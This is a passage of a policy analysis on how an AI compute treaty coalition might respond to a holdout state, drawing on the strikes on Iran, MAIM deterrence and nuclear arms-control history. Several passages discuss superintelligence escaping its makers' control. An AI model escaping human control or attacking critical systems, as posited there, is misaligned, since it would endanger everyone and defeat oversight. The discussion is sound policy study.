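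| Source | Estimate in June and July 2025 |
|---|---|
| President Trump | The enrichment sites were "obliterated" |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked early report | A delay of a few months |
| Director of the CIA | Several key facilities destroyed, which would take years to rebuild |
| Head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi | Iran could be enriching again within months |
| Pentagon | A delay of one to two years |

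Part of the disagreement was over what to measure. Iran might have been able to set up a few rows of surviving centrifuges within months, but a new plant the size of Natanz would take years. The leaked report was also preliminary, and its analysts had low confidence in it.

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's known operating enrichment plants. But Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. By November 2026, the IAEA had inspected only one site in Iran since the June war, the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026).

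Iran's enriched uranium may have survived the attack. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent on the day the attack began. That is still the latest figure, and the agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). IAEA chief Rafael Grossi has said that the stock could supply up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Iran would first have to enrich the uranium further and turn it into a working weapon.

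Iran may also have somewhere to enrich uranium. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day and they have never seen the plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report of November 2026 in which the agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material. Diplomats think the plant is in a tunnel network that the attackers bombed.

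The strikes destroyed most of Iran's known machines, but the world lost track of the material that matters most. A coalition that bombed a data centre could likewise lose track of chips the state had already moved or a half-trained model it had already copied.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. Associated Press listed mostly military targets, including command centres, air defences and missile sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that nuclear facilities were hit in this war too. In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites again. It said it would meet its obligations once conditions allowed.

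### Iran's debate about leaving the NPT

Iran was a member of the NPT when Israel and the United States bombed it, and some Iranian lawmakers have concluded that membership is worthless. *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster's English channel, reports that a group of them submitted a withdrawal bill on 20 September 2026 to the board that sets parliament's agenda. *Iranian parliamentary proposal to withdraw from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026), published the same day by the Egyptian outlet Veto, reports that one lawmaker, Hossein-Ali Haji-Deligani, had put forward an urgent motion, arguing that after two rounds of attacks the treaty brought Iran only harm. Another, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, said that higher officials had given instructions not to leave. He thought Iran should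 withdraw only once it had a nuclear weapon, because even debating withdrawal could harm Iran.

The campaign continued through the autumn. On 29 September a deputy speaker said that parliament would consider a proposal to withdraw (Israel National News' *Iranian official*, 2026). In November Iranian state media quoted a lawmaker who called withdrawal a "serious national demand" (Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, 2026). On 23 November the head of parliament's national security committee, Ebrahim Azizi, told Iran's Fars news agency that parliament would pass an exit law quickly once the country's leaders decided to leave (the Russian newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars*, 2026). No bill had passed by then, and the decision does not really belong to parliament. The threat to leave may be worth more to Iran than leaving, which would give the United States and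 Israel another reason to attack.

Analysts disagree about what other governments will learn from the strikes on Iran. Matthew Kroenig, an American strategist, argues that leaders tempted to start a secret weapons programme must now expect a confrontation with the Pentagon. The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* quotes his argument and rejects it. Just Security's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons*, written when the bombing began, predicted that the strikes would set Iran back only slightly and make an Iranian bomb more likely in the long run. It noted that American intelligence had consistently found that Iran was not building a weapon. Seventeen months later there was no public sign of an Iranian bomb, but this is weak evidence for either side because inspectors were shut out.

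### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to hold back AI development among great powers. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their argument runs as follows:

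1. A country with sole control of a superintelligence could overwhelm its rivals, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons.
2. The rivals cannot trust it not to do so, so they will treat the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They will therefore try to disable it, starting with spying and covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks and, if those fail, to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply.
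4. Each country expects this, so none makes a bid for dominance in the first place.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to disable a rival's dangerous AI project before it succeeds, whereas mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation after a nuclear attack. MAIM assumes that rivals can see such a project in time, can damage it, and would rather risk war than be dominated. To make the threats less dangerous, the proposal recommends agreed escalation ladders, more openness about data centres, and building them far from cities.

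A compute coalition would use a similar threat to enforce a treaty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed this in 2023, writing that members of an agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that both ideas assume there is some level of AI progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt before anyone builds a system smarter than humans.

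Critics doubt that governments could detect a rival's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress when a new algorithm can matter as much. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials in January 2025. Spies might also miss progress that is too fast or spread across many laboratories, and their spying could provoke a crisis because it looks like theft. A government that sees its rival stockpiling chips might attack what turns out to be an ordinary cloud service. If each side fears that the other is about to make this mistake, it has a reason to attack first.

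Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, so a country could advance without ever giving its rivals a clear reason to strike. They also think a state could rebuild its data centres, move the training elsewhere or spread it over many sites.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that there is at least one clear line: fully automated AI research, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human help. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that this could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. They answer that most projections say months to years, and that better monitoring would allow earlier lines. They also think a line doesn't have to be exact. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks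 on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test this. On dispersal, they argue that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and that protecting them would slow a developer down.

A compute agreement would make some of this easier, because the coalition could respond to a visible act such as expelling inspectors. But it would then have to judge how close the project was to anything dangerous without the inspectors' help.

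Another criticism, made in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), is that a state loses its AI programme whether it obeys the threat or ignores it, so it might as well keep building and hope that the attack fails. Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence is worth 100 to the holdout, stopping is worth nothing, and a successful attack would destroy the project and do 10 in other damage. If p is the chance that the attack succeeds, building is worth 100 × (1 − p) − 10p, so stopping is the better choice only if p is above about 91 percent. If the coalition also offers the holdout 20 for stopping, that threshold falls to about 73 percent. The threat is therefore much more useful when combined with an offer like those in a negotiated settlement.

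Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat helps even if it does not stop the project. The holdout would have to spend money to protect its data centres, and refusing all inspection and negotiation would show rivals what it intended. The second benefit is small against a holdout that has already announced its intentions.

### Data centres and enrichment plants as targets

| | Enrichment plant | Large AI data centre |
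|---|---|---|
| Protection | Can fit deep inside a mountain, as at Fordow | Usually above ground, because it needs so much cooling and electricity |
| Product | Uranium, which exists in one place at a time | Model weights, which anyone with access can copy |
| Replacement | Iran makes its own centrifuges | Most countries have to import chips |
| Other users | Few | Possibly hospitals, banks and foreign companies |
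| Main danger to people nearby | Toxic and mildly radioactive chemicals | Fire, and the loss of services that run there |

A data centre is easier to damage than a buried enrichment plant, but damaging it may achieve less. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a state could resume an interrupted run on other chips. It could also keep its training methods and any finished models. Bombing a site after the model has been copied elsewhere would only reduce how many copies the state could run and how quickly it could build a successor.

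The number of sites matters too. Suppose a holdout has 100,000 H100s divided equally among four data centres, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Destroying one data centre would extend the run to 39 days, and destroying three would extend it to nearly four months. To make the run take a year, the coalition would have to leave the state with no more than about 8,000 chips, the same number as in a negotiated cap.

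An attack that destroyed 90 percent of the chips would delay the state for longer, if the coalition also kept it from replacing them. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and the state's researchers tripled efficiency annually, the state would regain its former effective compute in about 2.3 years. If efficiency rose only 1.5-fold a year, recovery would take almost eight years. Much of this delay depends on the embargo, because without one a rich state could buy new chips as soon as it had somewhere to put them.

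Civilian use of a data centre would make any attack on it harder to justify. A site that trains a prohibited model may also process hospital records, and a government that feared an attack could deliberately put such services there. The coalition could ask companies to move essential services elsewhere before attacking, though that would warn the holdout. If the seized data centres belonged to American companies, the US government would have good reason to try disabling the chips remotely first.

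Covert sabotage avoids some of these problems, because it need not kill anyone and the target may not know whom to blame. But it becomes less effective as the target improves its defences. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other covert methods, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

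### Retaliation

The states that suffered the best-known attacks retaliated little at the time. Iraq was already fighting Iran in 1981, and Syria did nothing in 2007. In June 2025 Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, but it gave warning before firing at an American base in Qatar. Expecting so little retaliation next time would be risky. In October 2026, more than seven months after the second attack on Iran, Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) still described the United States as waging war on the country.

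Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* examines every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that the prospect of retaliation or foreign condemnation did not deter attackers. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways, and they were willing to accept severe consequences. This suggests that members who believed a holdout's AI threatened their survival might well attack it, even if the treaty did not mention force.

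That evidence comes mainly from attacks on states without nuclear weapons. Governments have been more cautious about attacking nuclear-armed states. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials discussed it in 1969, when China had a small arsenal. Neither government went ahead. In May 2025, India and Pakistan bombed each other, and the next month Ukrainian drones destroyed some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. India, Pakistan and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But none of those attacks threatened to take away something the government considered essential to its survival, and a holdout might see its superintelligence project that way.

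If the United States or China were the holdout, the coalition would be threatening a state that could destroy it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even sabotage might start a nuclear war. They think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to that of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates the danger of war with or without their proposal, which may be true but does not make a particular attack safer.

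A smaller holdout might have a nuclear-armed ally. In September 2025, for example, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan signed a defence pact under which an attack on one counts as an attack on both. The coalition would have to guess whether Pakistan would risk war with the United States and China over a Saudi data centre.

Even Scher and colleagues' premise that an outsider's superintelligence would be about as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange does not justify every attack. If bombing a nuclear-armed holdout carried a 10 percent risk of such an exchange, the attack would have to reduce the danger from the AI project by more than 10 percentage points to be worthwhile. Delaying the project by several years might achieve that if the coalition had a plan for using the time, but a delay of a few months might not.

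### Whether to keep force as a declared last resort

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor without needing a treaty clause, which supports Scher and colleagues' argument for writing the threat of attack into the treaty. A declared threat might also persuade a government to settle before it is attacked, and a government that knew exactly what would prompt an attack would be less likely to trigger one by accident.

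The main objection to threatening force is that it gives a state strong reasons to prepare. Before leaving the agreement, the state could disperse its chips, copy its models, move its laboratories under hospitals, and perhaps seek nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence from Iraq suggests that carrying out an attack would strengthen these motives further. If the coalition was unwilling to carry out its threat, the first state to defy the threat would weaken every other penalty in the agreement.

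Some researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, would rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience as an alternative to preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that making a country better able to withstand a rival's AI would weaken the incentive to race or attack. This approach is appealing if a rival's advanced AI is a military problem, like a better missile, but it would not help much against a superintelligence that escaped its makers' control, the danger the MIRI draft is meant to prevent.

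Force makes most sense against a non-nuclear state that has a few large sites, imports its chips and is still some way from finishing a dangerous model. Even then, the coalition would probably have to combine it with an embargo, and should expect to lose track of whatever survived. Against the United States, China or Russia, a threat to bomb data centres is hard to believe, and carrying it out could cause the kind of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent.

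If the coalition does declare the threat, it should also promise not to attack any state that keeps its declared sites open to inspectors and its large training runs stopped. Iran was in talks with the United States and had inspectors in its enrichment plants when the bombing began in June 2025, so members of a compute agreement might doubt that admitting inspectors would protect them. The promise would give members a stronger reason to stay and give a holdout a reason to let inspectors back in.

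## Keeping the agreement together if the holdout keeps building

If sanctions, negotiation and sabotage all fail to stop a holdout, the remaining members have to decide whether to keep their own limits or resume development to match it. Scher and colleagues think leaders might face a similar choice over a project they only suspect exists, weighing the danger of letting it continue against the danger of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

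### Staying or matching

A member can compare the expected loss from staying in the agreement with the expected loss from matching the holdout. The expected loss from staying is q × L, where q is the chance that the holdout succeeds while everyone else abstains, and L is what the member loses if that happens. The expected loss from matching is r × M, where r is the chance that someone succeeds once all the members resume, and M is what the member loses in that case. Suppose q is 0.2 and r is 0.6, with r higher because many more laboratories would be trying.

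| How the member sees superintelligence | L | M | Expected loss from staying | Expected loss from matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hazard to everyone, whoever builds it | 100 | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| A weapon that its builder can control | 100 | 20 | 20 | 12 |

A member that expects superintelligence to escape anyone's control should stay in the agreement, because racing only makes disaster more likely. If it instead expects the builder to keep control of it, the member mainly fears coming second, and racing gives it a chance of coming first. At these odds, matching is better whenever M is less than a third of L.

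Most governments would be unsure which view is right. Suppose a member thinks there is a chance h that a superintelligence would escape control, which would cost the member 100 no matter who built it. If it didn't escape, the figures in the weapon row would apply. M then averages 20 + 80h, and staying is better once h exceeds about 17 percent. This assumes that domination by a rival is as bad as extinction. If extinction is ten times worse, staying is better once h exceeds about 2 percent. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. A government that put h at 10 percent would race if it thought domination was as bad as extinction, and stay if it thought extinction was ten times worse.

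The coalition can also give members a reason to stay by making the holdout less likely to succeed. Even a member that sees superintelligence purely as a weapon should stay if q is below 12 percent. An embargo that fails to stop the project may therefore still keep the coalition together, provided members believe it has reduced the holdout's chances.

But members don't all decide at once. If one large member resumes development, the others face two projects instead of one, which gives the next member more reason to follow.

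### Why a threat to race is hard to believe

The coalition might try to deter the first defector by threatening that everyone will race if anyone does. The economist Scott Barrett has studied when states would carry out such threats, mostly using environmental treaties. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce these treaties. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) adds the demanding condition that, after a state defects, the others must prefer punishing it to overlooking the defection, both individually and as a group.

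A small example shows why it is difficult to keep the agreement together after a country leaves. Suppose each country gives up 3.5 by cooperating, and its cooperation provides a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. If four countries cooperate, each has a net gain of 0.5. If one leaves, the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they stop too. The country that left then gains nothing and has a reason to return.

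With five countries, each gains 1.5 from full cooperation. If one leaves, the other four still gain 0.5 each by carrying on, so they have no reason to stop. The country that left gains 4 without contributing anything. Full cooperation fails, even though it would produce a larger total gain than cooperation among four.

Barrett concludes that only a small number of countries can sustain full cooperation, though "small" might mean fewer than three for one problem and 200 for another. Nearly worldwide cooperation holds only when the total gains are small. A norm that states should obey the treaties they sign does not solve this, because no norm obliges them to sign.

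A threat to race the holdout fails Barrett's test for members that see superintelligence as a shared hazard, because carrying it out would raise their expected loss from 20 to 60, and the holdout would know that. Members that see superintelligence as a weapon would carry out the threat, but doing so would end the agreement.

The coalition therefore needs penalties that benefit the states imposing them, or at least cost them little. MIRI proposes banning imports of AI services from non-members, which would also protect members' companies from competitors that spend less on safety. A chip embargo is harder to sustain because the exporting companies lose sales, so other members might have to compensate them. Barrett points out that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change lacked the kind of trade restrictions that the Montreal Protocol used to deter countries from staying out.

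Barrett's model assumes that countries are identical and that each one's cooperation contributes equally. But the danger from AI depends mostly on the most advanced project, so a single holdout could do far more harm than a single polluter. This gives members a stronger reason to make sacrifices to stop the holdout, but less reason to keep their own limits once they believe they can't stop it.

### Why the NPT survived its outsiders

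Japan and South Korea did not build nuclear weapons after North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested its first bomb in October 2006, although both had the money, reactors and engineers to do so. After the test, Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, said that Japan would keep its policy against having nuclear weapons, although his foreign minister wanted a debate about it. The American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, flew to Tokyo and repeated her country's promise to defend Japan. Japan had also begun buying missile defences.

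American protection reduced the danger a North Korean bomb posed to these allies, since North Korea would expect retaliation if it used one. Building their own bombs would also have hurt them. Experts quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why U.S. Allies in Asia Are Chasing Nuclear Energy* think that even getting close to a bomb could bring sanctions on South Korea or lead the United States to withdraw its protection.

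The United States has had to renew its promise to defend South Korea as North Korea's arsenal has grown. In January 2023 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, suggested that his country might need its own nuclear weapons. That April the two governments issued the Washington Declaration and created a group to consult on nuclear planning. According to Perry World House's *Breaking Bad*, the United States also sought South Korea's written commitment to remain a non-nuclear member of the NPT.

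Most South Koreans still want their country to have nuclear weapons. Gallup Korea polled 1,001 adults in August 2026 and found 65 percent in favour and 30 percent against (Kim 2026, *65% of the public agree that "our country should have nuclear weapons too"*). Supporters of both main parties were in favour. Fear of defeat does not fully explain this, because 70 percent of respondents thought the South's armed forces were stronger than the North's, and only 39 percent thought the North might start a war.

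Officials and experts are more cautious about acquiring nuclear weapons. In a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, 75 percent of those in South Korea and nearly 80 percent of those in Japan were opposed or unsure. But *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang 2026) reports that support in either country could rise quickly if the other built a bomb. In an earlier CSIS survey of 175 South Koreans, half of those opposed would have changed their minds if the United States abandoned its commitments, according to NK News. American officials are not united against allies acquiring nuclear weapons either. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* describes a renewed debate in 2026 about letting some of them do so.

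A compute coalition would find it harder to make such promises. The United States can threaten North Korea with nuclear retaliation because it kept its own nuclear weapons, but coalition members would have no superintelligence of their own to use against the holdout's. They would have to rely on conventional or nuclear forces, which a superintelligence might be able to disable.

Governments can eventually accept a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, as they did with India. In 1974 India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada. The United States and other exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their export rules. India tested again in 1998, and the United States imposed sanctions but lifted most of them within three years. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their ban on nuclear trade with countries that refused full inspections.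 India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection and kept its weapons.

The United States wanted India as a partner against China, and companies wanted to sell India reactors. The exemption brought more of India's nuclear industry under inspection, but it also gave other states reason to think they might get nuclear trade without giving up their bombs. Pakistan asked for similar terms and did not get them.

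A compute coalition could reach a partial settlement with a holdout in the same way, but only if members could tolerate the system it had built. The world had 34 years between India's first nuclear test and the exemption to learn that it could accept an Indian bomb, but it might not have that long to find out whether an AI system was safe.

### How the INF Treaty and New START ended

Agreements between two great powers have been more fragile. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty led the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy 2,692 land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month*. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a new cruise missile that broke the treaty, and Russia made accusations of its own.

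On 1 February 2019 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, saying it could not be the only country "unilaterally bound by this treaty". President Putin suspended Russia's participation the next day and promised a "symmetrical" response. *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) adds that both governments were worried about China, which was free to build the banned missiles and opposed joining the treaty. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, complained that the United States and Russia had cancelled a treaty designed essentially for Europe, "and we are left sitting there".

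The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year, but the United States never formally answered. Russia then said it would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did.

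Replacing the treaty has proved difficult. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But no negotiations on limits were under way with Russia or China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, warns that the loss of the treaty's information exchanges will encourage each side to plan for the worst.

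Barrett's theory helps explain why these treaties were more fragile than the NPT. In a two-party treaty, nearly all of each side's benefit comes from the other's restraint, so neither has much reason to continue once the other stops. The NPT has about 190 members, and most of them still benefited from their neighbours' restraint after North Korea left.

### What members could do short of a full race

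The coalition could raise its training limit temporarily, for example to train a model that finds and repairs software flaws before the holdout's models can exploit them. The MIRI draft allows this through exemptions for supervised runs or a thirty-day emergency change. But in thirty days, 100,000 H100s could complete a run a hundred times the normal training limit, and members could not undo that training afterward. Any exception should therefore specify the run and its size, as well as a time limit.

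The coalition might also have to lower the limit if the holdout's more efficient methods leaked and let small clusters train dangerous models. That would bring inspectors to universities and small companies that could previously train models without permission.

A jointly supervised reserve would let members wait longer before deciding whether to match the holdout. They could keep 100,000 H100s switched off at sites guarded by several governments, with a research team ready to use them, and agree in advance on what would justify starting. The chips alone would cost about $3.1 billion at 2025 prices. The bigger drawback is that a host could seize its share and start building much sooner. New START's negotiators faced a similar problem with spare missile launchers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the treaty allowed 700 deployed launchers but only 800 in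 total, so that neither side could quickly deploy a large reserve. Dividing the chips among many hosts would make seizure less useful, but a joint project would then take longer to start.

Members could go further by training an advanced model together and locking it away. That would save time in an emergency, but someone could steal the weights. The members would also have built a system that the agreement prohibits because nobody knows how to make it safe.

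Security guarantees would help members that feared attack or blackmail. A powerful member could promise to defend them in return for their promise to keep to the limits, as the United States did with South Korea over nuclear weapons. The powerful member would have to pay for the forces and accept the risk of war, and its allies might still doubt that it would fight a state with much better AI.

Defences against misuse are easier to justify, because members would benefit from them even if the holdout failed. Members could repair vulnerable software, strengthen power grids, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile medical supplies. This would be expensive and take years. Scher and colleagues warn that even where defenders could eventually protect every critical system, models would probably learn to attack those systems before defenders finished. The defences are also unlikely to hold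 against a superintelligence that nobody controls.

Members would also want to keep the holdout's models from spreading. They could block its online services, order websites to remove its weights, and have inspectors check that large data centres were not running them. Companies in member states would lose access to better tools and might press their governments to leave the agreement. Smaller clusters would also go unchecked. Sixteen H100s, the most the MIRI draft allows outside monitored facilities, have about 1.3 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the weights of the largest open models of 2026. Scher and colleagues say that if a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments will have to control its use as well as training, which would be more invasive. Governments might then have to search private computers.

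A more speculative idea, which would take fewer resources, is to influence the future AI itself. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a widely endorsed public norm that states should gain nothing by breaking AI agreements. A superintelligence that shared human values might learn of the norm and refuse to reward the government that built it by cheating, and that government would have to consider this possibility before it started. Manheim accepts that an AI might not care about the norm, but argues that building such an AI would be even more foolish. A holdout confident that its system would obey orders would probably not be deterred. It might also try to remove the norm from the training data, though Manheim thinks this could be nearly impossible if the norm were well enough known.

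### If the holdout is the United States or China

If either founding power left, the other would have much less reason to keep its limits. Suppose the holdout's chance of succeeding alone is 0.5 instead of 0.2, and the chance that someone succeeds in a general race is still 0.6. On the earlier assumptions, the remaining power should stay only if it puts the chance of losing control above 79 percent, up from 17 percent with the weaker holdout. If extinction is ten times as bad as domination, the threshold rises from 2 percent to 28 percent.

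A founder's departure would leave the Executive Council with one member, unless the founders had admitted others. Under the MIRI draft, that member could act alone to order inspections, appoint the director-general and amend the agreement. Smaller states would then be keeping strict limits under the authority of a government that was tempted to race. The draft could avoid this by requiring the council to admit several other states as soon as a founder gave notice.

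The remaining members might be able to suspend their limits without leaving. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a multilateral treaty may suspend its duties if another party's serious breach radically changes the position of every party. Training a prohibited model during the notice period would probably qualify, but training one after a lawful exit would not. Suspending the limits might preserve the chip registers and inspections, which would make the limits easier to restore. It would also let every member train larger models in the meantime.

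The two powers might still agree on a looser limit. The remaining power could promise to stay under it as long as the other did, as Russia proposed when New START was about to expire. Without inspectors, neither could count the FLOP in the other's training runs, so they would do better to limit the number and size of large data centres, which satellites can see. Such a limit would slow both countries but allow much larger training runs than the original agreement, and a better algorithm could make it useless.

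Smaller members would have some leverage over either power. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea control essential steps in chipmaking, so together they could slow a great power's production of new chips, though not affect the chips it already had. But doing so would risk their own security. South Korea could hardly refuse to sell memory chips to the United States while relying on American nuclear weapons to deter North Korea.
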